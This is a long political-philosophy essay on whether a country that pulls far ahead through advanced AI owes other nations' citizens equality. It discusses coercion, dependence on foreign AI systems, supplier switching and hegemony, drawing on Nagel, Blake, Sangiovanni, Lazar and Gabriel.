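In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect its business. Other doctors began to use forceps only after a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723.

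The Chamberlens coerced nobody, but people died because of their secrecy, so it is easy to condemn them without any theory of equality. The same would be true of a leader that kept a malaria vaccine to itself. It is harder to say what is wrong if the leader withholds a new kind of seed that would raise the farmer's income from 39 units to 60. She isn't in severe need, and she is as free as she was before anyone invented the seed, so she has no complaint under Nagel's theory.

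A leader that wanted to outgrow everyone would have to keep secrets and also punish its own companies for selling abroad. Those companies could demand a justification, since the leader would be coercing them in their own name. But Nagel's argument about customs officers implies that the farmer could not demand an egalitarian justification just because the leader's police had stopped someone from selling her a seed.

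Stopping people abroad from copying the technology would raise harder questions. If the farmer's cousin takes apart an imported robot and starts building copies, the leader might press the cousin's government to close his workshop. Local police would close it under a local patent law, so Nagel could say that the cousin should complain to his own government. Tan would disagree, because he argues that patent rules and the rule that each state owns the resources inside its borders already form a system of property law that people everywhere must live under. If so, Blake's reason for comparing people's shares within a state also applies between states.

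The philosopher Samuel Freeman, who defends Rawls, replies that such rules exist only because separate states make laws and sign treaties. Tan answers that this explains where the rules came from but not whom they bind. Tan seems right, and his point would be stronger if one country dictated everyone's patent law, though that country would already be doing more than outgrowing the others.

Robert Nozick, a libertarian who opposed redistribution even within a state, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because other people are no worse off than if he had never invented it. But he thought nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The leader's secret seed is like the drug, while most of the sun's energy is like the water hole, at least if other countries would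 have been able to use it later. So even a libertarian could say that the leader had to compensate everyone else for taking it. The amount would depend on what they had lost, however, and for a country a century away from space travel, that might be very little.

### Dictated terms

A leader with 98 percent of world output could get almost any terms it wanted, so Nagel could hardly call its trade deals ordinary bargains. For example, the farmer's country might have copper that is worth 10 units a year per inhabitant to the leader and costs 1 unit to mine. No other buyer could pay more than 2 units, so the leader would pay 2.

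This looks like exploitation, which can occur between people who don't share a state. A fair price might be 5 or 6 units. But even if the leader gave up its entire profit and paid 10, the farmer would gain only 8 units a year, and the gap between her and one of its citizens would still be more than 4,950. An unfair bargain gives her a claim to better terms, beyond what the humanitarian duty requires, but better terms would still leave her far from equality.

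Offering a low price is not ordinarily coercive. Threatening to stop all trade unless the farmer's government rewrites its land law is more plausibly coercive, though Blake might still say that the leading country was coercing the government, not the farmer. Rawls would have a clearer objection, because he wants peoples to be able to negotiate as equals. The leading country might satisfy him by submitting to binding arbitration or letting poor countries bargain together.

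Relational cosmopolitans think world trade already ties people together closely enough to ground claims to equality, so they would say the farmer had such a claim before the leader pulled ahead. But in Davidson's scenario the leader would have an incentive to stop trading with her country, and on many relational views, ending that trade would weaken her claim. A theory that gives her a claim to equality whatever the leader does has to base it on something other than trade.

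### Parfit's divided world

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) imagines a world whose two halves know nothing about each other, perhaps because nobody has crossed the Atlantic yet. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In another, everyone is at 140. The numbers stand for how well off people are, not money, so an extra unit is an equal benefit to anyone who gets it.

People are better off on average in the unequal version, at 150 against 140, but someone might still think the equal version is better. Parfit infers that this person must think inequality is bad in itself, since the two halves have no contact and so inequality can't cause envy or give some people power over others. He calls this view telic egalitarianism. It has no obvious limits in space or time, so a telic egalitarian should also regret that Inca peasants were worse off than people are now.

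Parfit contrasts this with deontic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is objectionable only when it is unjust and that injustice always involves wrongdoing. Nobody in the divided world has wronged anyone on the other side, so a deontic egalitarian has no objection to the inequality between them.

Someone might also prefer the equal version because they think benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Moving to the equal version gives 40 units to each person at 100 and takes 60 from each person at 200, and they might think the 40 units outweigh the 60. Parfit calls this the priority view. It avoids telic egalitarianism's awkward implication that a disaster would make the world better in one respect if it brought everyone at 200 down to 100 and helped nobody.

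Both views apply to the farmer whether or not the leader trades with her, and they still apply once she reaches 10 units, when the humanitarian duty stops. But they are views about which outcomes are better, and they don't by themselves establish who has to bring those outcomes about. In the divided world, nobody is able to. The leader could send the farmer something, so it has a reason to, but a reason to improve things is not necessarily a duty of justice.

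Nagel could accept all of this. In an earlier essay, which Parfit discusses, he called equality good in itself. That fits the revised version of his theory, in which inequality is bad everywhere but unjust only within states.

### Born in the wrong country

Luck egalitarianism is the view that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. If the farmer's brother works half as many hours because he would rather fish, he can't complain that he earns less. But neither chose to be born outside the leading country. In *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005), Simon Caney argues that people who object when class or race limits someone's opportunities should also object when nationality does, because nobody chooses any of these.

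Tan also begins from the arbitrariness of birthplace. Defenders of the political conception usually assume that nobody has to justify inequality between two people until someone points to a tie between them. Tan replies that equality is just as plausible a starting point. He adds that even if shared coercion is enough to create a duty of equality, the duty might exist without it. He is right about that, but Nagel can claim that his own starting point is just as plausible, so neither makes much progress by demanding that the other justify his starting point first.

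The scenario helps luck egalitarians answer one objection. People in rich countries often say they worked for what they have, and many did. But if AI systems did nearly all the work, a child born in the leading country could expect 5,000 units a year whether or not she ever had a job. Her grandparents might deserve some credit for building the first systems, but she would have done no more to earn that income than the farmer's daughter.

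Still, someone can agree that the farmer is unlucky and doubt that anyone has to compensate her. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that people start to disagree at this point, especially about duties that others may enforce. A man who never finds a partner may be much unluckier than his happily married neighbor, but nobody owes him a marriage. Money is easier to transfer than affection, but the leading country's citizens might still agree that the farmer's position was unfair and give generously, while denying that their government had the right to tax them to help her.

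The citizens think that nobody would be entitled to force them to pay, not even their own tax office, which certainly could. Tan's point that a duty can exist without an enforcer doesn't answer this objection. Tan illustrates the point with the United Nations target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their GDP in development aid, which many people regard as a duty although nobody can make governments meet it.

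Tan has a better answer in a footnote. Following Rawls, he says that being born in a particular place is a natural fact, neither just nor unjust. It becomes a matter of justice because global institutions turn it into a disadvantage. Immigration law keeps the farmer out of the leading country, and patent law keeps her from copying its machines. The citizens who uphold those laws help put her at a disadvantage, so she can ask for more than generosity. But this reply makes her claim depend on institutions after all, so it would not help anyone in Parfit's divided world.

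A luck egalitarian who wants to include those people has to say that unfairness alone is enough to justify a tax. Many people seem to accept this within a country. Governments tax healthy people to support people born with disabilities, and hardly anyone thinks the justification is that the state caused the disabilities. Nagel would say that shared citizenship explains this. To settle the matter, we would need a case in which people who share no state clearly owe one another an enforceable duty of equality. Nearly everyone agrees about cases such as a famine abroad, but these involve severe need, and both sides can explain a duty to help people in severe need.

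### A claim to benefit

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid much of this dispute by defending something weaker than equality. They argue that the benefits of advanced technology belong to the world, by which they mean only that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from it, not just to have the opportunity. This claim is separate from any right to a say in how the technology is governed. It allows inventors to earn more than other people but rules out a right to keep all the benefits. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the argument would apply to his own employer.

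The two philosophers offer five arguments, the first about human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 includes a right to share in the benefits of science, and rights to health and education are hard to fulfill without technology. The philosophers admit that this argument may not cover every technology, that the duty may fall on states before inventors, and that it ends once everyone's rights are fulfilled. The duty therefore resembles the humanitarian one. But they also suggest that the standard for a decent life may rise as technology improves. If a decent life came to include new medicines and a good AI tutor, raising its cost from 10 units a year to 45, the farmer's 39 would no longer be enough.

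Their argument from beneficence has no such ceiling. If people can do something extremely good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it. A citizen with an income of 5,000 units could give the farmer 20 and lose only 0.4 percent of it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that advanced AI is expensive to build, and that philosophers disagree about whether to measure a sacrifice in absolute terms or against the good it does. Some doubt that beneficence is a duty. Even if it is, this moderate version of the duty stops requiring gifts once they become a serious burden, which could happen long before incomes were equal.

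The third argument is luck egalitarianism applied to technology. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a rich country. Besides the doubt about enforceable duties, one objection is that money might help unlucky people more, so it is unclear why they should have a claim to technology. The reply is that technology has an especially large effect on people's later opportunities, and that rich countries are not sending enough money.

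Gabriel and Kasirzadeh next appeal to what they call the global tree of knowledge. AI companies rely on centuries of mathematics, on publicly funded research, and on the work of today's teachers and miners around the world, so fairness requires them to give something back. Training a model on public knowledge is hardly passive, so the companies can't rely on Nozick's view that people who passively benefit from others' efforts need not pay for them. A more serious problem is that farmers, small children and people on remote islands may have contributed nothing. The main reply is that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to share with everyone. That is a good reason to set up a universal scheme, but it doesn't show that someone who contributed nothing has a claim of her own. It is also unclear whether the debt is a fixed sum, which would soon be trivial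 to a country growing this fast, or more like a royalty, which would grow with its economy.

The last argument, made by relational cosmopolitans, is that principles of justice apply to the world economy. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that theorists disagree about how demanding those principles are, but they think today's economy violates even the weaker ones and that people who control powerful technology share the duty to correct this. Since the duty arises from unjust institutions, it might shrink if the institutions became fair or if the leading country stopped taking part in them.

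The arguments start from such different premises that a person can reject two or three of them and still accept the conclusion. But under most of them, the farmer would have no grounds to object to the gap itself once she had good health care, some generous help and a fair return on what her country contributed. The exceptions are the argument from luck and the most demanding versions of the argument from institutions.

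One proposal that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention is a "Windfall Trust" for everyone alive, which would receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI. In year 49 of the earlier example, 1 percent of the leader's output would be 50 units. Giving all of it to the follower would raise that country's output from 98 to 148 and the farmer's income from about 39 to about 59. She would clearly benefit, but the leader's economy would still be 33 times as large as her country's.

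## A country whose AI systems run daily life abroad

A country trying to outgrow all others would have to keep its technology at home. If it sold AI systems everywhere instead, other countries could come to depend on them for routine government and business. This is the farmer's original situation, in which a foreign state arranges much of her life without giving her orders. Her bank, her clinic, her children's school and the local police all belong to her own country, but they pay to use models that foreign officials can alter or switch off.

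Suppose her bank can afford 1,000 seed loans a year and 4,000 farmers apply. The model ranks her 800th, so she would get a loan and earn 26 units instead of 20. Then the officials learn that borrowers who live far from a paved road default more often, and they adjust the model accordingly. She drops to 1,300th and gets no loan. The officials have never heard of her and want nothing from her, but their adjustment lowers her earnings by 6 units, or almost a quarter.

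### Threats, refusals and changed options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces most modern accounts of coercion to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Roughly, one person coerces another when he credibly announces that something bad will follow if she does a certain thing, and she avoids doing it partly for that reason. The officials who adjusted the loan model announced nothing to the farmer and weren't trying to stop her from doing anything, so on this account they didn't coerce her, however much she lost.

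They could still use the systems to coerce her government. Suppose they say they will shut down the clinics' system unless her country lets their navy use its ports. This sounds like a threat, but suppliers are usually free to set terms, and an electric company that cuts off customers who don't pay isn't coercing them. Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by whether refusing would leave someone worse off than some baseline. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does what he wants. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat him.

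The baseline for the clinics changes over time. In the first year they still have enough doctors and their own records, so a proposal to supply the system in return for use of the ports is an offer. After ten years the country has trained few new doctors, and a shutdown would close half the clinics. If the government refused use of the ports then, people would be far worse off than they expect to be, and probably worse off than they ought to be, since a supplier that has encouraged people to rely on it owes them time to find a replacement.

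Blake prefers the moral baseline. Sangiovanni (2016) explains in *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?* that, for Blake, a proposal is coercive only if it would leave people worse off than they morally ought to be. The threat to the clinics might meet this test, in which case the foreign state would owe the country some remedy. But that state would have coerced a government over one decision, whereas Blake's argument for equality is about a legal system that coerces individuals throughout their lives.

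The foreign state could also withdraw the system without demanding anything. On Nozick's account, this refusal to supply isn't coercive, because the country could do nothing to prevent it. It could still be a serious wrong. A surgeon has no right to walk out in the middle of an operation, even though leaving doesn't coerce the patient.

Some philosophers think that even an offer can be coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Zimmerman's example of a destitute person on an island who accepts work for very little pay because the alternative is worse. The employer has been stopping anyone from building boats. Zimmerman compares the offer with the life the worker would have had without that interference, when the worker could have left and earned more. A state that sold cheap AI systems while stopping its customers from getting the chips to run their own would be doing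 much the same. One could say that restricting the chips is coercive and the offer is not, but the customers would have nearly the same complaint.

The farmer also faces force from her own country's officials. Suppose the tax office uses a foreign model to value land. The model overvalues her field, she can't pay the tax, and a bailiff takes the field. Her own state has coerced her, but foreign officials determined how much she owed. On Blake's theory, her government has to justify the result to her. It may be unable to, because it didn't choose the valuation method and doesn't know how the model works. Blake's argument could therefore extend to whoever did choose the method. Blake could answer that parliament can overrule the valuation or cancel the contract, which is a good answer as long as parliament really has those powers.

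Nagel would find the case easier, because the foreign state sells a service and doesn't tell the farmer that she has a duty to obey it. He also treats an association as voluntary even if leaving it would be very hard. On his theory, she should complain to her own government.

### The state that lost its police

Sangiovanni thinks a duty of equality does not come from coercion. In 2007 he imagined a just state in which a terrorist attack disables the police and army for several years. Crime rises, but most people keep obeying the law out of solidarity, and everyone knows that most others will too. The legislature still meets, people still write wills, and arbitrators still settle disputes. Then some rich citizens announce they no longer have to pay high taxes, since nobody can force them to.

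This could happen in the country with the 40 percent inheritance tax, where the child of poor parents can expect 30 units a year with the tax and only 20 without it. If equality depends on coercion, she would lose her claim to the other 10 units when the police lost their weapons. That is hard to believe, because nothing else about the society would have changed.

Blake replies that such a society is very unlikely. Sangiovanni answers that a thought experiment doesn't have to be likely, and that most people already obey the law for reasons other than fear of punishment. Blake's better reply is that the disarmed state can still threaten to exclude lawbreakers from the protection of its laws. So Sangiovanni changes the example to one where everyone knows that people who stop paying will keep all their rights, and the rich pay anyway out of a sense of fair play. The tax still seems just as fair.

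Sangiovanni argues that disapproval is coercive only if it is excessive or pushes people to do something wrong. A critic who calls the neighbors' disapproval a coercive penalty would first have to show that the rich don't owe the tax, which is the point in dispute.

One weakness of the example is that these citizens lived under enforced laws for decades and expect to again, so someone could say their duty is left over from the years when the state had police. To rule this out, we would have to imagine a society that never had police. People may be less sure what to say about that society, but it isn't clear why a child born there would have a weaker complaint about the rules of inheritance.

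Even if the example succeeds, it shows only that equality can be a duty without coercion. *A Brief for Pluralism* accepts this, because it treats coercion as one ground of justice among others. Sangiovanni therefore also argues that coercion adds nothing even where it exists. He compares two threats to break a car owner's arm, one to make her lend the car to her son for a party and the other to get the car in time to save ten people from drowning. Only the second threat is justifiable, because its purpose matters more, and saving ten lives would matter just as much if she handed over the keys willingly. The interests that justify the threat also belong to the ten people, not to the car owner.

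If this is right, coercion makes an act harder to justify but doesn't determine whose interests count in the justification, or how much. Blake needs coercion to determine both, since he thinks a state must compare the shares of the people it coerces and may leave out everyone else's. Property law is different, as he could repeat, because it settles the shares themselves, but that doesn't make foreigners' shares irrelevant. If a law left a homeless citizen with slightly less but fed thousands of people abroad, the state might justify it by pointing to the people it fed.

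Blake's moral baseline also implies that a perfectly just tax isn't coercive, because it leaves nobody worse off than they ought to be. His argument would then require equality in every state except the most just ones. He could avoid this problem by using what people expect as the baseline instead, but then more of what states do to one another might count as coercion, including the threat to the clinics.

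### Equality as a fair return

In Sangiovanni's own theory, people owe one another equality when they jointly maintain the goods that each needs to develop and follow a plan of life. These goods include secure property, a working market and a legal system. Heaney explains the theory with a minimal state that provides only courts, police and an army. Its rich citizens could not have kept their money unless poorer people had respected their property, paid taxes and obeyed the courts, even if the rich think they made it without anyone's help. The rich therefore owe those people a fair return, which for Sangiovanni means equality.

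Everyone who contributes has the same claim to a return, regardless of how much they put in, and obeying the law and paying taxes is enough to count as contributing. The theory therefore supports the demands of disabled citizens who help maintain a society whose buildings and working hours exclude them.

Sangiovanni limits full equality to the state for factual reasons. He says international bodies have authority over only a few matters, depend on states to carry out their decisions, and lack the money, courts and officials to keep a society going. He thinks people who share a regional institution such as the European Union owe one another something between full equality and what they owe everyone else. A foreign state that ran other countries' banks, clinics, schools and tax offices would have many of the means that international bodies lack. But for full equality to apply, the people who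 used its systems would also have to help maintain what its own citizens need.

### What foreign users contribute

The most obvious contribution is money. Suppose the foreign state has 100 million citizens, and a billion people abroad use its systems. If each user pays half a unit a year, mostly through bank charges and taxes, the total is 500 million units, or 5 per citizen. Ordinarily, a customer who pays a fair price gets the service in return and has no further claim. But if the fees also pay for research and data centers that the citizens' own hospitals use, foreign users are helping to maintain something the citizens need.

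They also provide data. The farmer's repayments and illnesses become records that engineers can use to improve the models, including the versions used by the foreign citizens. Her own records make almost no difference, but neither do one taxpayer's payments, and Sangiovanni's theory still counts those. A better objection is that engineers might stop needing the data. If they could train new models on simulated patients, this part of her claim would cover only the data she had already provided.

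Some people abroad work on the systems, for example by labeling images or correcting a model's diagnoses. They receive wages in return, though perhaps unfair ones. Most users, including the farmer, do no such work.

The remaining contribution is compliance, which matters most in the example of the minimal state. The farmer repays her loans, answers the clinic's questions honestly and waits her turn. This keeps her own country's bank and clinic running. It isn't obvious that her compliance helps sustain the foreign state's courts and schools, which would still be there if she stopped.

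Heaney accepts Sangiovanni's principle but argues that international ownership of capital and some kinds of trade already meet it. One could make a similar case about AI. A citizen who owns shares in the company that built the loan model gets part of his income from the farmer's country. He relies on its courts to enforce the company's contracts and on its people to respect the company's property, just as the rich man in the minimal state relies on his poorer neighbors. This seems right, but it more clearly supports a claim to a fair share of the 5 units each citizen gets from abroad than a claim about the whole 80-unit gap.

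The theory also has the awkward implication that a state would owe less to the people who depended on it most completely. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) quotes a French government report warning that falling behind in AI means "a one-way dependence on other countries." If equality is a return for contributions, a country in that position has very little claim to it. The foreign citizens would lose nothing if the farmer stopped using their systems, so they would owe her no return, and she might even owe them one.

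Advanced AI would make this implication even harder to accept by also changing what the foreign state's own citizens contribute. If machines did nearly all the work, most citizens would contribute little besides obeying the law and respecting property. Sangiovanni thinks that is enough for equality. But the farmer also follows rules written by the foreign state's officials and respects its companies' property. The remaining difference is that the citizens' compliance maintains the central institutions, while hers maintains a distant branch. If both populations used the same credit network and medical system, and these would fail without the cooperation of both, even this difference would largely disappear.

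### Governing without commands

Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, the first of two lectures on how algorithms govern people, offers another way to describe the foreign officials' power. He discusses systems through which people deal with one another, such as search engines, online marketplaces and chatbots. In his terms, to govern is to settle on the basic rules of an institution or community, put them into practice and, if necessary, enforce them. A legislature does this by telling people what to do and punishing those who refuse, while software can remove the option to refuse. Meta, for example, made it impossible for one avatar in its virtual world to enter another's personal space, instead of telling users not to grope one another's avatars.

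Lazar imagines a virtual city called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time and software makes every forbidden act impossible. Residents cannot steal or commit assault, so the designers need no police and never have to tell anyone to obey. But the residents can still ask what gives the designers the right to choose the rules. Lazar concludes that philosophers have been wrong to treat political authority as mainly a right to make and enforce laws.

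Pre-Emptopolis is a serious problem for Nagel's condition of claimed authority. Real tyrants may always claim obedience as a duty, as his defenders say, because ruling by fear alone is hard. The designers of Pre-Emptopolis have no such reason to claim it, because their control is complete without anyone's cooperation. On Nagel's theory, they then wouldn't have to justify the residents' shares.

Lazar's argument applies across borders fairly easily. He points out that laws tend to stop at the border, while these systems can connect people in different countries. He worries that unaccountable power threatens people's liberty, their standing as equals and their ability to run their common life, and none of these concerns depends on citizenship. He thinks the right to govern has to come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures. In the example above, foreign users outnumber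 the state's citizens ten to one, so the citizens would be unlikely to accept a joint vote, but they could let each country set the rules for its own use of the systems.

However, people can gain a say in the rules without gaining a share of the money. Lazar himself distinguishes living together as equals from having equal amounts of some good. If the farmer's country gained control of the loan model, she might get her loan and earn 26 units, but the foreign citizen would still have 100.

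Lazar also excludes many of the systems in her life, because he doesn't count software that only helps an official decide, such as a risk score that a judge consults before granting bail. The map of police patrols and the ranking of patients are outside his account as long as police officers and nurses make the decisions. But there can be very little difference between helping an official decide and making the decision. If a nurse has thirty seconds for each patient and never departs from the ranking, whoever designed the ranking has effectively decided which patients wait.

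His comparison with law shows why the farmer might be better off with a threat. People can't adjust their behavior to a law they have never heard of, so laws have to be public to work, and this gives people a chance to criticize and resist them. A loan model works just as well if its rules are secret, so the farmer may never find out about the paved road, whereas someone who is fined usually knows which rule she broke.

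Algorithmic power makes it easier to say who is responsible. Nagel's defenders can argue that nobody runs the world economy or designed the pattern of incomes it produces. But Lazar notes that the people who run a large platform can decide to change how it treats billions of users. Similarly, the officials who moved the farmer from 800th place to 1,300th could move her back.

### AI as part of the basic structure

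Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI has become part of what Rawls called the basic structure, because institutions use it to help decide who gets loans, housing, welfare payments and parole. He concludes that Rawls's principles should apply to these systems too.

Gabriel's two reasons for this are that AI systems profoundly affect people's life chances and that they affect whether dealings between people remain fair over time. He quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who observed that a credit model can make its own predictions come true. Suppose the farmer borrows 10 units for seed, which will bring in an extra 13. At 10 percent interest, she repays 11 and keeps 2. If the model labels her a bad risk, the bank charges 40 percent and she owes 14, more than the seed brings in. She defaults, her score falls further, and the next loan costs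 even more. No single lender has treated her unfairly, but over twenty years she may lose her farm.

The resulting standard requires a system to do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design could. Being unbiased or better than what came before isn't enough. Its operators also have to explain it in ordinary language and give a public reason for using it, so they couldn't justify it by their profits alone.

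Gabriel writes about the citizens of one society and makes no claim about foreigners. But he doesn't mention citizenship in either of his reasons, and Abizadeh has made the general point that institutions can deeply affect people outside them. Such effects were a weak argument for equality when the example was a polluted river, but they are a much stronger one here, because systems that allocate credit, care and schooling affect most of what a person can do with her life.

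It still matters whose shares a system determines. The clinic's model ranks the farmer only against other patients in her own country. If it treats remote villages unfairly, she can object to the ranking, and both her government and the foreign officials may owe her an explanation. But the ranking isn't the reason the foreign citizen has 100 units, so a fairer ranking wouldn't necessarily reduce the gap between them.

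The case would be different if one model allocated a limited supply of loans or medicine among people in both countries, and its rules sent most of it to the foreign citizens. The same decision would then give the farmer a smaller share and the foreign citizen a larger one. The foreign state would have to justify that difference, just as a legislature has to justify a property law that favors the rich. Gabriel's argument therefore applies across borders most clearly where one set of rules divides something between the two populations.

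Ecuador has used the US dollar as its currency since 2000. The Federal Reserve sets its policy for American conditions, Ecuadorians have no vote on it, and abandoning the dollar would be risky. Yet few people conclude that Americans owe Ecuadorians equal incomes. This suggests that depending on one foreign institution, even a very important one, isn't enough to create such a duty. But a country that also relied on a foreign state for its credit scores, school places and tax assessments would be much closer to belonging to that state's basic structure.

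### What one government could withdraw in 2026

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Even if every American were one of them, more than 800 million would live elsewhere. Reaching these people isn't the same as governing them, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe, or even for advice about a rash, can ignore the answer. A farmer doesn't have that choice when a lender uses an AI model to reject her loan application.

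The United States is aiming for something closer to the farmer's case. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a program to export American AI in complete packages of chips, data centers, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care and agriculture. A country that bought one could run many of its public services on it. The customer would usually be a government or company that chose to buy, and it could write conditions about future access into the contract.

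The US government showed in June 2026 that it can also withdraw AI from foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the American company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting off the two models for everyone, including Americans, and it did so on June 12. Its less powerful models stayed available.

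The government did not publish the order at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but an official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. Access returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In October, an analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

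The order coerced Anthropic, but it required nothing of users abroad, so for them it was a refusal to supply rather than a threat. Still, it showed that one government could make a leading model unavailable worldwide almost at once, without consulting the people who used it. A clinic that had built its work around Fable 5 would have had no warning and no right of appeal, though it would have had other models to use.

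### Switching to another supplier

The best reason to deny that this kind of dependence amounts to rule is that other models are available. A government that dislikes its supplier can find another one, which gives the supplier a reason to treat it well. Citizens can't switch to another state's laws unless they emigrate.

As far as the models themselves were concerned, switching was a realistic option in December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. By his calculation, the best model anyone could download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. For many purposes, it would have been about as good as the best models of September. Moonshot could stop releasing new versions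 but couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

A downloaded model is only part of a working system. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, argue that a country's independence in AI is a matter of degree and depends on data, computing power and local values as well as models. A country may store all its data at home and still rely on foreign cloud services, on chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan or South Korea, and on updates that gradually change how a model behaves. In their formal model, a country's control over its AI models depends partly on its data capacity multiplied by its computing capacity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A country with 0.8 for data and 0.1 for computing gets 0.08, and increasing computing to 0.8 raises this to 0.64. Free models therefore help a country much less if it lacks the computing power to run them.

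One way to judge whether a country can really leave is to compare how long it would need to replace a system with how long its people could manage without it. Suppose a country's clinics can work on paper for two months. Its government could then refuse almost any demand if a replacement took one month, but would have to agree to nearly anything if it took two years.

Several developments could make leaving unrealistic. Rival models might fall too far behind to do the job, as a bank's old fraud detector could if criminals had the newest AI. The leading state might control the chip supply, or punish other countries for selling their chips. The farmer's country might lose the doctors and administrators who knew how to work without the system. Foreign banks and hospitals might refuse records that the leading state's systems had not certified, so even an equally good replacement would cut the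 country off from everyone else. As of December 2026, no single state had brought about all these conditions together.

A country's ability to switch AI systems doesn't necessarily help a farmer who lives there. She can't choose her clinic's software, and her government may like a system that helps it watch its opponents. If the government could switch and refuses to, her first complaint is against it. The foreign state may share the blame, particularly if it knows what the system is for, but it can still say that her government made the choice.

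The option to leave also matters less on Sangiovanni's theory than on Nagel's. In a note about the disarmed state, Sangiovanni supposes that the poor could emigrate to countries that would treat them no worse than the rich want to. He denies that the rich could then tell them to accept a less equal society or leave. People who have helped maintain a society don't lose their claim to a fair return because they could have gone elsewhere. If foreign users had made the same kind of contribution, the freedom to leave wouldn't cancel what they were owed. But being able to leave easily often indicates that they were only customers. A woman who has bought bread from the same baker for thirty years has helped keep the bakery open, but she has no claim to an equal share of its profits.

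If leaving became impossible, the farmer's country would suffer domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. Its clinics might run perfectly for fifty years and still depend on the goodwill of foreign officials. Equal incomes would not solve this, because the officials could take back the money that made them equal. The country would need control over the systems, perhaps through copies of the models on its own computers, a right to change their rules and several years' notice before any withdrawal.

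A foreign state that granted all this could reasonably tell the farmer to take her complaint about the loan to her own parliament, which could now change the model. She might still be owed something for the data and money she had contributed, but her income could stay at 20 units without the foreign state having decided that it should. If the state refused to give up control, it would have to defend the loan rules to her itself. Wherever those rules divided credit between her and its own citizens, it would also have to defend the gap between them.

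## A country that enforces its will everywhere

Suppose one country's lead in AI gives it weapons that no other army can resist and surveillance good enough to reveal any attempt to build a rival. It can forbid other governments to arm themselves and impose rules on any population it chooses, with machines doing most of the work that its soldiers and police used to do. Nobody can refuse its demands, because it can use force anywhere. If it only supplied AI systems, it could punish other countries by withdrawing them, but a country that had learned to manage without them could refuse.

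Nick Bostrom calls a world order of this kind a singleton, in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions and can prevent any threat to its position. A democratic world government would also be a singleton, but the one considered here is a nation-state whose citizens average 100 units a year, while the farmer has 20. No country had this much power in December 2026, partly because several states had nuclear weapons that no rival could be sure of disabling.

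Under Nagel's theory, what such a state owes the farmer depends on how it rules, not how strong it is. It could threaten governments, make law for individuals, or rule through governments it had installed.

### Threats to governments

The hegemon might give orders only to governments. It would forbid them to build advanced AI or long-range weapons and attack any government that tried. It would leave everything else to them, so the farmer's parliament would still write her country's tax and property laws. Nagel would say that the hegemon owes her no equality, because it doesn't tell her what she ought to do or act in her name. Blake would agree, because the hegemon coerces her government and not her.

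This answer is less convincing if AI does most of the world's work, since a ban on building AI would then resemble a ban on owning land in a farming society. Suppose the farmer's country could raise her income from 20 units to 60 by building its own systems. Her government bans this, and the local police enforce the ban, but only because the hegemon would attack otherwise. On Nagel's theory, she should complain to her own government, which doesn't dare lift the ban. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, argues that citizens can't fully control a state that is subject to an outside power. To some extent, he writes, such a state will "channel that external power into their lives."

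The farmer can therefore reasonably ask the hegemon itself to justify the ban. It may be able to, since the world might be far more dangerous if many countries had such weapons. But even if the ban is justified, it doesn't follow that she should bear its cost. A government that floods a valley to protect a whole province owes compensation to the people who lived there, even if the province badly needed the dam. By the same reasoning, the hegemon might owe her up to 40 units a year. That debt is large, but it depends on what the ban cost her, so it wouldn't grow if the hegemon's citizens became ten times richer for some other reason.

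### Law for everyone

The hegemon might instead extend its own law to the whole world. That law would determine who can own land, inventions and AI systems. The hegemon would tax the farmer 2 units a year, and its courts would convict people who don't pay. Its officials would tell the farmer that she has a duty to obey, and that the law protects her from war and theft.

This state coerces her directly, claims her obedience, and sets the terms on which she works and owns property. She has no vote, but Nagel doesn't require one, and a hegemon with courts and tax offices on every continent would claim at least as much authority as the colonial regimes he thinks meet his condition. It would be a world sovereign on Nagel's terms, and its citizens would owe equality to everyone on earth.

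Suppose the code's strict patent rules keep the farmer at 20 units, and weaker rules would raise her to 35 while lowering a typical citizen of the hegemon to 90. Today, Nagel would treat patent rules as a matter for governments to bargain over. Under the world code, the strict rules would be unjust in the same way as an inheritance law that favored the rich. The hegemon's citizens would owe the farmer their support for fairer rules, and so would a dentist in Geneva and a landlord in her own capital, because all of them would live under the same code.

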